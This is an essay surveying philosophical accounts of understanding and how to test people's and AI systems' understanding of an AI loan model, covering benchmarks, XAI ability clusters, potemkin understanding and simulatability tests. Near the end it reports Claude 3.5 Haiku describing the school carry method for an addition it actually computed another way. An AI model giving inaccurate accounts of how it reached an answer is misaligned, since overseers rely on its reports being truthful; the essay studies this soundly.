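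A tester also has to check which theory a correct answer reflects. A student who has memorized the gas law (pressure times volume is proportional to temperature) can see from the equation that heating a gas at a fixed volume raises its pressure. She has recognized a consequence of that law without any picture of molecules. To test whether the kinetic theory is intelligible to her, we could ask whether helium or a heavier gas escapes faster through a pinhole at the same temperature and pressure. The answer doesn't follow from the gas law, but the kinetic theory implies that helium escapes faster because its atoms move faster.

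De Regt's test is easy to apply to the loan model. A reader who can use the rule should recognize, without calculating, that extra debt never helps an applicant and extra income never hurts. She should also see that no income makes up for having spent only one year in the job. However, the reader who believes that income minus debt must be at least 35, with two years in the job, would recognize the same consequences, because none of them depends on the amounts.

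### Intelligibility outside physics

De Regt developed his theory mainly from the history of physics. The 2026 paper, whose ten authors include both working scientists and philosophers, examines how far the theory applies in nine disciplines.

Chemistry fits this account of understanding well. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for all but the tiniest molecules, so chemists picture orbitals, the regions where a molecule's electrons are likely to be. They can often judge whether two molecules will react by imagining whether the molecules could approach each other so that their orbitals overlap. In astrophysics, a computer does the exact calculations, and scientists have to work out how a simulation's assumptions led to its results. Some do this by imagining the system changing over time, while others prefer a mathematical derivation.

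De Regt's test is harder to apply to neuroscience, because the field has many models and hardly any fundamental theories. Kostić and Khalifa therefore proposed replacing "theory" with "representation" in the test, and de Regt and colleagues suggest the same change to his criterion for understanding. An explanation would then need to involve an intelligible representation of the phenomenon, which could be a model. This change still doesn't cover every case. Natural historians who study animal behaviour seldom need exact calculations, so their ability to manage without them means little. The 2026 paper suggests that biology will need several tests of intelligibility.

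The change from theories to representations is useful for judging explanations of AI systems, since a lender's letter or a chart of debt limits is not really a scientific theory. The discussion of engineering is also relevant, because engineers use several kinds of model to explain accidents. A linear model traces a single chain of causes, which makes it suitable for assigning blame. A systemic model includes many interacting factors and is better for preventing future accidents. The lender's explanation gives a single cause, like a linear model, but an auditor would want something closer to a systemic one.

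This survey is weaker evidence for de Regt's theory than it may seem. De Regt and colleagues set out to highlight practices the theory can account for, and claim only that it accommodates each discipline at least in part. They also admit that psychological theories often explain only how something could happen, so the criterion would have to be broader to include them. If a theory changes its terms for neuroscience, adds tests for biology and loosens its idea of explanation for psychology, its success in all three fields is only weak support for it.

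### Whether ease depends on training

De Regt accepts that the same theory can be intelligible to an expert but not to a beginner, because what is easy for one may be impossible for the other. For example, geomorphologists study why a river that splits in two keeps both branches or loses one, and geologists study how rivers abandoned their channels in the distant past. These processes are closely connected, but each group needs different training to follow the other's theories, and the two groups still have no common understanding of the subject.

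De Regt and colleagues argue that the test for intelligibility is objective even though its results vary between groups, so intelligibility isn't only a matter of taste. This seems right, because whether a particular chemist can predict a reaction without calculating is a matter of fact. But a result applies only to people with similar training. If a company tests its explanations on data scientists and they do well, that isn't much evidence that loan applicants would do well too.

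Intelligibility can depend on how a theory is represented, so a writer can sometimes make up for a reader's lack of training. An applicant who hasn't used algebra since school may struggle with "income minus twice the debt must be at least 20" but do better with the equivalent "you need an income of 20, plus 2 more for every 1 you owe". If she then answers correctly, we should conclude that the obstacle was the first wording, not the difficulty of the model.

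### Newman's inferential model

Mark Newman thinks de Regt asks for too much. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, he considers an explanation of why aeroplanes stay up. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it, and faster air exerts less pressure, so the higher pressure underneath holds the plane up. To calculate the total force on a real plane, an engineer has to add up the pressure over its surface. Newman says he can follow this explanation and see what the calculation involves, but couldn't perform it. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that he doesn't understand why planes stay up.

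De Regt's supporters can point out that his test requires only qualitative consequences, and that passing it isn't necessary for understanding. Newman anticipates this reply and says that a layperson might see that a faster plane gets more lift, but that this isn't much of a scientific explanation. He actually writes that lift increases linearly with speed, which is wrong. If nothing else changes, it increases with the square of the speed. His mistake supports his point, because it shows that someone can be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size.

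Newman's own account draws on research into how people read. Psychologists distinguish several levels at which a reader may represent a text, four of which matter here. The lowest contains just the words, and the next contains the meanings of the individual sentences. At the third level, the reader builds a situation model, which represents how the things described affect one another. At the fourth, she builds a problem model to solve a particular problem with the help of formal knowledge. According to Newman, understanding an explanation requires a good situation model but not a problem model.

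Readers build a situation model by making inferences, often without noticing. If we read that a driver tossed a cigarette out of the window and that a fire then destroyed many acres of forest, we infer that the cigarette started the fire, though neither sentence says so. Newman cites Cain and colleagues (2001), who found that children with poor reading comprehension were worse than others at drawing inferences from a text, and that poor memory didn't explain the difference. The children seemed unable to select the relevant information even when they remembered it. On Newman's account, understanding a scientific explanation means having correctly inferred what its terms refer to, how its causes work and what follows from what, and having fitted the result into one's other beliefs.

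Suppose a model refuses a loan when the applicant's income minus twice their debt is below 20. Someone shows a reader that 50 minus twice 18 is 14, which is below 20, and she sees why the model refused the loan. But when we ask her for the highest debt the model would accept at an income of 64, she doesn't know how to begin. The answer is 22, because 64 − 44 = 20. Newman would say that she understands the refusal but can't solve the new problem. If he is right, some people who understood what they read will fail a test made up of new problems.

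Someone can also calculate correctly with a law without knowing why it holds. Snell's law relates the angle at which light enters water to the angle at which it continues. A student with a calculator can work out that light arriving at 45 degrees from the vertical continues at about 32 degrees, without any idea why light bends. Newman calls this "plug and chug". He says the inferences that matter are those that show *why* the cause has its effect, which makes his account more demanding than de Regt's in one respect. A reader of the lender's rule may be able to use it perfectly and recognize all its consequences without knowing why the lender counts debt twice. On Newman's view, she is missing part of the explanation.

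Newman also argues that de Regt tells us how to recognize understanding, but not what it is. The distinction is fair but hard to maintain when we test people, because a tester can find out whether a reader has a situation model only by asking her questions, and the revealing questions are often small problems. Newman's distinction is a reason to keep those problems easy, so that a wrong answer doesn't just reflect poor problem-solving.

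### Are the abilities special?

Philosophers who think that understanding is a kind of knowledge can accept everything Hills says about abilities. Khalifa thinks these abilities are ordinary, and gives the ability to use concepts correctly as an example. Emily Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, argues that the abilities involved in understanding are the same kind found in ordinary factual knowledge and are unlike practical know-how.

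Morita sets out how Sullivan applies this to Hills's list. Following an explanation takes the ability to comprehend sentences, which people also need to learn facts from others. For drawing conclusions, Sullivan gives the example of a detective who finds out that a client's wife is having an affair. He knows this only because he can tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which means drawing the right conclusions from the information he has. For similar cases, Sullivan points out that people know a fact only if they would also have got things right in slightly different conditions. In her version of the house fire, old 9-volt batteries started it, and she thinks a person who knows this should be able to say that the fire wouldn't have happened with AA batteries.

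Xingming Hu argues for a similar conclusion with the example of a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't answer when someone asks what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu concludes that she doesn't *know* that her push is the cause. He argues more generally that to know the cause of something, we have to be able to rule out other possible causes. If we can rule one out, we can answer a what-if question about it, by saying that the effect would have happened without it.

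Morita replies that Sullivan confuses the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities that make up understanding. Suppose Alice has good reason to trust her chemistry textbook. She reads that the ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that one side of it carries a slight negative charge, because it has the shape of a pyramid. She learned this by using her ability to judge textbooks. That ability doesn't enable her to work out from the bent shape of a water molecule that water is polar too, or to say whether ammonia would still be polar if its molecules were flat triangles. It wouldn't be, because the pulls on the electrons would cancel out. So Alice knows the cause of ammonia's polarity without understanding it.

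Similarly, in the fire example, the homeowner's daughter can know on good authority that 9-volt batteries started the fire and have no idea whether AA batteries would have done so. To tell, she would need to know something about how the batteries caused it. The two terminals of a 9-volt battery are close together on top, so a stray piece of metal can connect them and create heat, whereas an AA battery's terminals are at opposite ends.

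Morita concedes more to Hu. He agrees that someone who knows the cause of an event must be able to answer some what-if questions, but thinks she can do so because she already understands what a cause is. For example, he knows that a car crash near the station would have happened even if his cat hadn't been sitting on his keyboard, though he has no idea what caused the crash. Similarly, anyone who knows what "because" means can read that the model refused a loan because the debt was too high and say that a low enough debt would have helped. This answer shows that she understands the word "because", but gives little evidence of whether she understands the model.

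Harder questions are more informative. In one of Morita's examples, Bob has learned that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation. Morita thinks that if Bob also understands why, he should be able to say whether the same applies to water draining from a bath. It doesn't, because the effect of the rotation matters only over large distances. Morita admits that this is a high standard. It may be too high, since a student could explain typhoons quite well without having thought about small-scale effects.

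Morita seems to be right that Alice and the daughter know a cause without understanding. But he replies only to philosophers who say that knowledge and understanding involve the same abilities. Others, including Sliwa, can say of Alice what reductionists say of Pritchard's son, that she lacks some further knowledge. She doesn't know that a molecule is polar when the pulls on its electrons fail to cancel, and if she learned this, she could deal with water too. In Morita's example, Bob has read the same chemistry book as Alice with the same background knowledge, and only he can answer the question about flat molecules. But Bob may have worked out the point about cancelling pulls as he read, and so now know something that Alice doesn't. Morita leaves open what enabled Bob to succeed.

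### Skills and responsibility

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, agrees that understanding involves being able to do things, but thinks "ability" is too broad. Seeing is an ability, but someone with slightly better eyesight doesn't understand more just because they see more detail. A radiologist's ability to spot tumours in X-rays is different, because she had to learn it and she directs her attention deliberately as she scans the image. Stuart calls abilities like hers skills.

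On his account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she meets two conditions:

1. She has the skills to manipulate the system, or parts of it, robustly and successfully in order to achieve her goals.
2. She is responsible for having gained those skills, so that she deserves praise for them.

The better developed her skills are, the more pragmatic understanding she has. One sign of a well-developed skill is that it still works when circumstances change. Stuart doesn't require her to be able to describe her method, unlike John Bengson, who thinks practical understanding consists in grasping a method intellectually, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart cites a four-year study by Luana Poliseli, who found that ecologists often developed their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. The adviser who can fix loan applications but can't explain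 them would have a good deal of pragmatic understanding on this account.

Stuart's second condition is harder to accept. Zagzebski points out that some understanding is very easy, such as understanding a stop sign. Stuart answers that this may be a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise, either because the task is so simple or because the hard work of learning to read was done long ago. But some people do difficult things with little effort. Dellsén's Alice (not Morita's) derived the Pythagorean theorem unaided when she first encountered geometry. If she did it through sheer talent, she seems to deserve little credit for gaining the skill, yet she surely understands the proof. The second condition seems to describe when understanding is admirable rather than when a person has it.

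Stuart follows what he says is the majority view among philosophers of AI, that present systems can't be responsible for what they do. If so, they can't have pragmatic understanding, though people can use them to improve their own skills. Stuart therefore disagrees with both Barman and colleagues (2024) and Krenn and colleagues. Barman and colleagues judge people and machines alike by what they can do, including how well they explain a phenomenon and answer what-if questions about it. Krenn and colleagues would ask whether a machine can teach a person what it has understood. A behavioural test can't settle this disagreement, because two systems with the same score may differ in whether they are responsible for their skills.

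### Fluency with a false theory

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. The theory was easy to use. According to the theory, a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. A chemist could correctly infer from this, without calculation, that the candle would burn longer in a bigger jar. But phlogiston does not exist, and the candle actually goes out because it has used up too much of the oxygen.

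The theory was therefore intelligible in de Regt's sense, at least to chemists with the right training, but the accounts differ on whether those chemists understood combustion. They did not satisfy Hills's conditions, because they believed the wrong reason. Trout requires beliefs that are at least approximately true for genuine understanding, and Newman infers that Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, therefore failed to understand combustion. De Regt requires a theory to fit the observations but not to be true, so his verdict depends on which observations we consider. The theory fit observations of candles in jars well, but it fit those of metals poorly, because metals gain weight when they burn although the theory held that they lose phlogiston. Stuart can say that a chemist who skilfully controlled and measured combustion had pragmatic understanding, even if he misdescribed what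 he was working with.

These verdicts are about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The chemists understood the phlogiston theory and how to handle burning materials, but not why things burn. Fluency with a theory is good evidence that a person understands the theory, but it is evidence that they understand the world only to the extent that the theory is accurate.

The same applies to the reader who believes that income minus debt must be at least 35. She predicts without hesitation that the model will approve an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 40, and she is wrong. A second reader has learned the correct rule but forgets to double the debt, and gives the same wrong answer. We can tell the two errors apart by asking each reader to write down the rule before answering. The first reader applied a false rule correctly and needs a better explanation of the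 model, while the second misapplied the true rule and needs practice using it.

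## From an account of understanding to a test score

A tester needs more than one question to tell a false rule from a misapplied one. To choose the questions systematically, the tester needs a list of what a person who understands can do. The tester also needs a way to turn the answers into a score. Two research groups published such lists in 2024, one to grade anyone's understanding of a scientific phenomenon and the other to specify what different people need to understand about an AI system.

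### What, why and what-if questions

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, took de Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon, which scientists either meet or fail, and turned it into a matter of degree. The agent might be a student, a language model or a person working with one. How well the agent understands a phenomenon depends on how far the agent meets three conditions:

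1. The agent has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon.
2. The agent can produce explanations of it that are free of contradictions and fit the observations.
3. The agent can draw a broad range of relevant, correct what-if inferences about it.

A tester can measure each condition with its own type of question.

| Type | Example from science | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
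| What | What is the charge of the electron? | What is the lowest margin the model accepts? |
| Why | Why do hedgehogs and bears both hibernate? | Why did the model refuse both an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 18 and one with an income of 40 and a debt of 15? |
| What if | How would a weight on a spring move if the spring were stiffer? | What would the model have decided if her debt had been 16? |

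Barman and colleagues recommend varying the why-questions so that people can't answer them from memory. For example, someone who has memorized "her debt was too high" can say why the model refused our applicant, but that sentence doesn't explain why the model refused her rather than a man with the same debt and an income of 60. What-if questions can also go beyond the system's own variables, such as what happens if the spring breaks or if the lender drops the two-year requirement.

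In practice, Barman and colleagues' first condition requires only that the agent can get the relevant information, whether from memory, a database or the internet. They deny that understanding requires any particular mental representation.

The score is a weighted count of correct answers. The experts who write a test choose the questions, and the pass mark can vary with the context. The choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose a test of the loan model has four questions of each type. An applicant who has studied the rule and can recite it, but struggles to apply it, takes the test. So does the adviser who can fix applications but can't explain them.

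| | What (of 4) | Why (of 4) | What if (of 4) | Equal weights (of 12) | Weights 1, 2, 3 (of 24) | Weights 1, 3, 1 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Adviser | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 10 |

Depending on the weights, the adviser scores higher, the applicant scores higher, or the two tie. The three-part criterion gives no basis for choosing the weights, so it seems better to report the three scores separately.

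A reviewer asked Barman and colleagues why they kept the what- and why-questions if the ability to answer what-if questions is enough for understanding. They replied that someone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not the other way round. A test with only what-if questions would therefore give a person who can explain a phenomenon but can't yet reason about changes to it the same zero as a person who knows nothing. Including the what- and why-questions shows how far each person has got.

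This is a good reason, but the adviser is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who can answer what-if questions can also give explanations. Her case is another reason to keep the why-questions, because it shows that people can fail them after passing the supposedly harder level.

Barman and colleagues called on scientific communities to write tests for their own fields and pool them in an open Scientific Understanding Benchmark, but did not write a finished test themselves. They also suggested testing students before and after a lesson to measure what a teacher had passed on. WhatIfBench's what-if questions cover only the highest of the three levels.

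### Different abilities for different people

A loan applicant and the loan model's developer don't need the same score on the same test. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the abilities involved in understanding an AI system into six clusters. The table applies these clusters to the loan model.

| Cluster | What the person can do | Loan example | Who might need it |
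|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what an output means | See that "declined" means no loan | Anyone who receives a decision |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output is adequate | Suspect a mistake when the model refuses someone with an income of 90, no debt and ten years in the job | An applicant who suspects unfair treatment |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | Expect a refusal at an income of 80 and a debt of 40 | Someone deciding whether to apply |
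| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | Work out that paying off 3 will bring approval | A refused applicant, or a developer fixing a fault |
| Explaining | Describe the causes of an output, or how the parts work together | Say how income and debt combine | A loan officer who answers complaints |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that meets given requirements | Write a rule that satisfies the lender's limits on risk | A developer |

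Their example is a system that ranks job applicants. April, whom the company rejected, may want to assess whether her sex or ethnicity counted against her, or to intervene by improving her application for the next round. Sam, an auditor, has to assess the system's decisions as a whole and predict that they will stay fair. If they are unfair, a developer has to intervene on the system itself.

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with the more demanding ones higher up, but a person can have a higher ability without a lower one. A reader might explain the lender's rule perfectly but not know whether counting debt twice is reasonable, so she could explain the decisions without being able to fully assess them. Not every explanation should aim for the top of the pyramid, since someone like April doesn't need to be able to design a hiring system.

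The clusters also require different questions. To predict, a person reasons from an application to a decision, whereas to intervene she reasons backwards from the decision she wants. A tester might ask how much debt an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 18 must pay off to be approved. A reader who thinks the model simply refuses debts above 15 will say 3, but the answer is 8, because 40 − 20 = 20. A question about intervening can have several right answers, since a higher income would also work. The tester can check any answer by submitting the changed application to the model.

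Speith and colleagues found existing experiments that tested people on assessing, predicting, intervening and explaining, but knew of none that tested designing. They left the question of which experiments best measure each ability to later research.

Maya Krishnan doubts that defining understanding is worth the effort. She argues that if we want AI systems to be fair, we should work on fairness directly. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals often require the same ability, and that we need a separate measure of understanding to tell whether explanations help achieve those goals. The loan model supports the second point. If more applicants succeed on their second attempt after the lender starts sending explanations, the explanations may have helped them, or the lender may have lowered the required margin at the same time.

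### The argument for judging by behaviour

Barman and colleagues hold what they call a behavioural conception of understanding, on which understanding is an ability to perform certain tasks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We judge other people's understanding by what they do, for instance in examinations, and not by inspecting the mechanisms in their heads.
2. Nobody has shown that only mechanisms like ours can produce understanding.
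3. The feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.
4. What understanding adds to knowledge is the skill of using it, and testers can observe skills.
5. So we should judge any agent's understanding, including a machine's, by how well the agent performs.

The argument is aimed at critics such as Luciano Floridi, who doubts that language models understand anything, because they don't work the way brains do.

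The first premise is true, but it concerns how we find out whether someone understands. A doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever, but the fever isn't the reading. Speith and colleagues consider the related objection that a person can understand something without being able to show it. An applicant who has just had a stroke may understand exactly why the lender refused her but be unable to say so.

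The fourth premise has a similar weakness. Barman and colleagues concede in a footnote that we also test knowledge by observing an ability, that of answering questions correctly. Most philosophers still regard knowledge as a state of mind. If we can test for a state of mind through answers, then testing understanding through performance doesn't show that understanding is a skill.

The second premise shows at most that an agent can understand without a human brain. It doesn't follow that any mechanism that produces the right answers is enough for understanding.

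Speith and colleagues avoid most of these problems by claiming only that abilities are the most useful way to describe and measure understanding for research on AI explanations, not that understanding consists in abilities. They accept that, on a more demanding view of understanding, a test of abilities is a fallible sign of it. Barman and colleagues sometimes retreat to a similar position, as when they write that understanding "is, or at least involves," an ability. The difference between the stronger and weaker claims matters for people who give all the right answers in the wrong way.

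### A person who memorized every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends back the next line. It could converse sensibly up to that length, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

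A much smaller version uses the loan model. There are 101 whole-number incomes from 0 to 100 and 51 whole-number debts from 0 to 50, which makes 5,151 pairs. Suppose a woman memorizes the model's decision for every pair, with the applicant's time in the job fixed at five years, and never notices a pattern. She can predict any of these decisions and answer what-if questions by recalling two entries. To work out how much debt an applicant should pay off, she can go down the list until she reaches an approval.

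This woman has memorized her table of decisions, so a tester can't take it away as they could the clerk's printed one. She isn't guessing, so she seems to have the ability to predict, which Speith and colleagues describe as reliably anticipating what a system will do. Yet it is hard to believe that she understands why the model decides as it does.

A tester could ask her about a pair outside her list, such as an income of 120 and a debt of 45. She would have no answer, while someone who knew the rule would calculate 120 − 90 = 30 and predict approval. But her list, like the clerk's table, could be longer, and it could include the explanation to give for each decision. If she still wouldn't understand, then understanding can't simply be the ability to give the right answers.

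The argument is a much weaker objection to using tests as evidence, because such lists soon become too long to learn as factors are added. Including years in the job, with 41 possible values, brings the number of cases to 211,191. Ten factors with a hundred possible values each give 10²⁰ cases. A person who does well on cases drawn at random from so many must be using something other than a list. The practical danger is in small tests, where a company might show people twenty practice applications and then ask about the same twenty.

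*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a small neural network that researchers trained on clock-style addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. At first, the network seemed to memorize its examples and did badly on new ones. A researcher left it training during a vacation and came back to find that it could also solve new problems. It had replaced the memorized answers with a compact procedure that treats numbers as angles on circles. Testing it only on the original examples would not have revealed the change.

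### Whether compression is what is missing

The obvious difference between the woman and someone who knows the rule is that the rule is much shorter than what the woman uses instead. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression", and Wilkenfeld later defended a version of this view in philosophy. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think comprehension and compression are closely connected but not identical.

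They measure compression by counting bits, or binary digits. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits needed to store some data without looking for patterns. Let *L*(*M*) be the number needed to store a model or rule, and *L*(*D*|*M*) the number needed to store whatever the rule leaves unsettled. The rule compresses the data if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*)

With the pairs in an agreed order, each loan decision takes one bit, so the woman's list takes 5,151 bits. The rule "approve if income - 2*debt >= 20" has 32 characters, so it takes 256 bits at the usual 8 bits per character, and it has no exceptions. Other readers have a short rule but would also need a list of the cases it gets wrong. The table gives the approximate length of the shortest such list that doesn't rely on any pattern in the errors.

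| What the person stores | Wrong decisions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 0 | 0 | 5,151 | 5,151 |
| "Approve if debt <= 15" | 1,185 | 168 | about 4,000 | about 4,200 |
| "Approve if income - debt >= 35" | 650 | 240 | about 2,800 | about 3,100 |
| "Approve if income - 2*debt >= 20" | 0 | 256 | 0 | 256 |

The totals rank the four people sensibly, but compression can't be all there is to understanding, because a person can also compress data by exploiting patterns that have little to do with the subject. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who copies the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets in shorthand. The copy is much shorter because it exploits a pattern in the notation, but the stenographer can't use it to predict where Venus will be next month. Johannes Kepler compressed the same records into three laws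 by exploiting a pattern in the planets' motion, and he could use those laws to predict where Venus would be.

On Queloz and Beckmann's account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes new cases easier to predict. A person doesn't have to store separately what she can predict, so compression is a result of understanding.

The emphasis on new cases seems right. Suppose a clerk has memorized only the lowest acceptable income for each debt: 20 for a debt of 0, 22 for a debt of 1, up to 120 for a debt of 50. These 51 numbers take 7 bits each, or 357 bits, which is nearly as short as the rule. But if he hasn't noticed that they go up by 2 each time, he can't work out the lowest acceptable income for a debt of 51. For debts up to 1,000, his list would be at least about twenty times as long, while the rule would stay the same.

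A tester can't measure how many bits a person's model takes up, but Queloz and Beckmann suggest signs to look for. A person with a compact model can usually state its principle briefly and deal with unfamiliar cases, and her mistakes form a pattern. The last sign is especially useful because it can appear even when every question comes from the memorized list. If the woman's memory occasionally fails, she might say that the model refuses an income of 90 with a debt of 5 but approves an income of 89 with the same debt. Nobody following a sensible rule would believe both. The reader who thinks income minus debt must be at least 35 makes more mistakes, but they all fall between her cut-off and the true one. Careless arithmetic can also produce scattered errors, so a tester should repeat the questions that got odd answers before drawing a conclusion.

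These signs don't all have to appear together. A chess grandmaster may have a compact sense of a position that she can't put into words, and Queloz and Beckmann count this as understanding. They think people value principles they can state because people need to show others that they are competent and to teach what they know. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it may end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which good predictions come from a model too complicated for anyone to follow.

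### Why a test can work for people and fail for machines

Teachers test a subject with a few questions rather than every possible one because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal condition on tests.

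"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents a person's interpretation of a concept as a function *f*, which assigns 1 to everything the person counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must hold the correct interpretation. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f*\*. The name refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

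Suppose people could interpret the loan model in only four ways: the full rule, the rule without the two-year requirement, "refuse above a debt of 15", and "income minus debt must be at least 35, with two years in the job". Two questions would then form a keystone.

| Interpretation | Income 80, debt 40, five years | Income 50, debt 12, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule (correct) | refuse | refuse |
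| No two-year requirement | refuse | approve |
| Refuse above a debt of 15 | refuse | approve |
| Income minus debt at least 35, with two years | approve | refuse |

Only a person with the full rule gets both right. But a computer program that refuses every application would also get both right, despite being wrong about every applicant the model approves. The same questions are therefore a valid test for people with these four interpretations but not for the program. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human examinations are valid for language models if the models interpret concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough that the models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

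To find out whether language models have such misunderstandings, they tested seven, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define a concept, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a concept has understood it. It then had to use the concept to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples for classification, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from an online forum for signs of bias.

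The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the generating tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating, failing 23 per cent of the tasks, and Qwen2-VL did worst, failing 62 per cent.

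In one case, GPT-4o gave a combination of responses that is hard to imagine from a person. It correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Using definitions as keystones is also a problem, because plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. A correct definition followed by mistakes therefore isn't a failure specific to machines. The rhyming example is better evidence than the averages because its combination of answers is strange.

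Queloz and Beckmann dispute that there is nothing behind the façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, so it had some of the relevant abilities. They argue that a language model has many mechanisms working in parallel, and that it may use different ones to explain a task and to perform it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total and another computed the last digit, 5. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying.

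If this is right, we can't infer much about a language model's other abilities from its success or failure at one kind of task. Researchers trained the model GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it did well partly by relying on actors' names. Another model, which gave directions for taxis in Manhattan, made illegal turns on difficult routes because it lost track of its location, even though researchers later recovered an accurate street map from inside it. Queloz and Beckmann therefore want to judge AI understanding partly by examining the mechanisms that produce the answers. Barman and colleagues think this is unnecessary.

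This is another reason to report scores for what-, why- and what-if questions separately. In people, the abilities usually go together, so a good explanation is some evidence that a person can also predict, but with a machine each ability needs its own test. The same caution applies to students drilled on past papers, who can pass a well-designed examination without the understanding it normally indicates, because the examiners chose the questions with ordinary students in mind.

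### Explanations, calculators and AI systems as aids

The tester has to decide what people may keep with them during the test. Taking away the lender's letter makes it partly a test of memory, but an applicant has little need to remember a letter she will have at home when she reapplies. If she keeps it, though, she can answer some questions by copying. The simplest solution is to let her keep the letter and ask only questions whose answers aren't in it.

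A calculator prevents arithmetic errors without supplying the rule. It helps someone who knows the rule but works out 50 − 36 as 24, while someone who forgets to double the debt will still get the wrong answer. However, a calculator programmed with the lender's rule answers the question by itself.

An AI system can do the same for nearly any question. Barman and colleagues include "model-augmented humans" among the agents they want to test, so they would score a person and an AI system together. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly allow that a scientist and a model can understand as a pair. Such a score is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for the person's own. To find out what the person contributes, a tester also needs to test the AI system alone. If the system gets 36 questions out of 40 right by itself and the pair also gets 36, the person may have only passed on its answers. If the pair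 gets 39, the person has probably caught some of its mistakes.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that whether scientists can answer for their work without AI matters more than whether they used AI to produce it. Universities and journals can check that ability in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, but nobody can observe how a researcher worked in private. Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to be able to explain a result, challenge it, and carry on if a particular AI system is no longer available. A loan officer who reads out an AI system's explanations might satisfy her customers every day without being able to do any of these things.

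Help during learning can also lower a person's later score without help. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI assistance while learning a new programming library later showed weaker conceptual understanding and were worse at finding errors. The assistance also didn't save them a significant amount of time. A test that allowed the assistant throughout could have missed this loss of understanding and skill.

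Understanding can depend on other people. Scientists have always relied on colleagues, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something that no member fully grasps, if its members grasp different parts. They think depending on an expert is acceptable because someone still understands and can be questioned. A lender could therefore test its loan department as a team, with one member answering questions about debt and another about employment. But if every member answered by consulting the same AI system, the team's high score would not show that anyone in the department understood the model.

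## Predicting what a model will do: simulatability tests

A lender could test how well its loan officers understand a model by asking them to predict its decisions on new applications. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, credit Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim with describing two tests of this kind in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do with an altered version of that input.

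### The procedure

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies some inputs together with the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. She predicts the model's outputs for new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She studies the same examples again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the outputs for the inputs from step 2 a second time.

In the counterfactual test, she might learn that the model refused an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 18, and predict what it would decide if the income were 60. She then reads an explanation of the original refusal and makes the same prediction again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) represents the two predictions as

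P(*x*, *y*, *x*′) and P(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

Here P is whoever makes the prediction, *x* is the original input, *y* is the model's output, *x*′ is the altered input and *e* is the explanation. The two predictions differ only in whether P has seen *e*.

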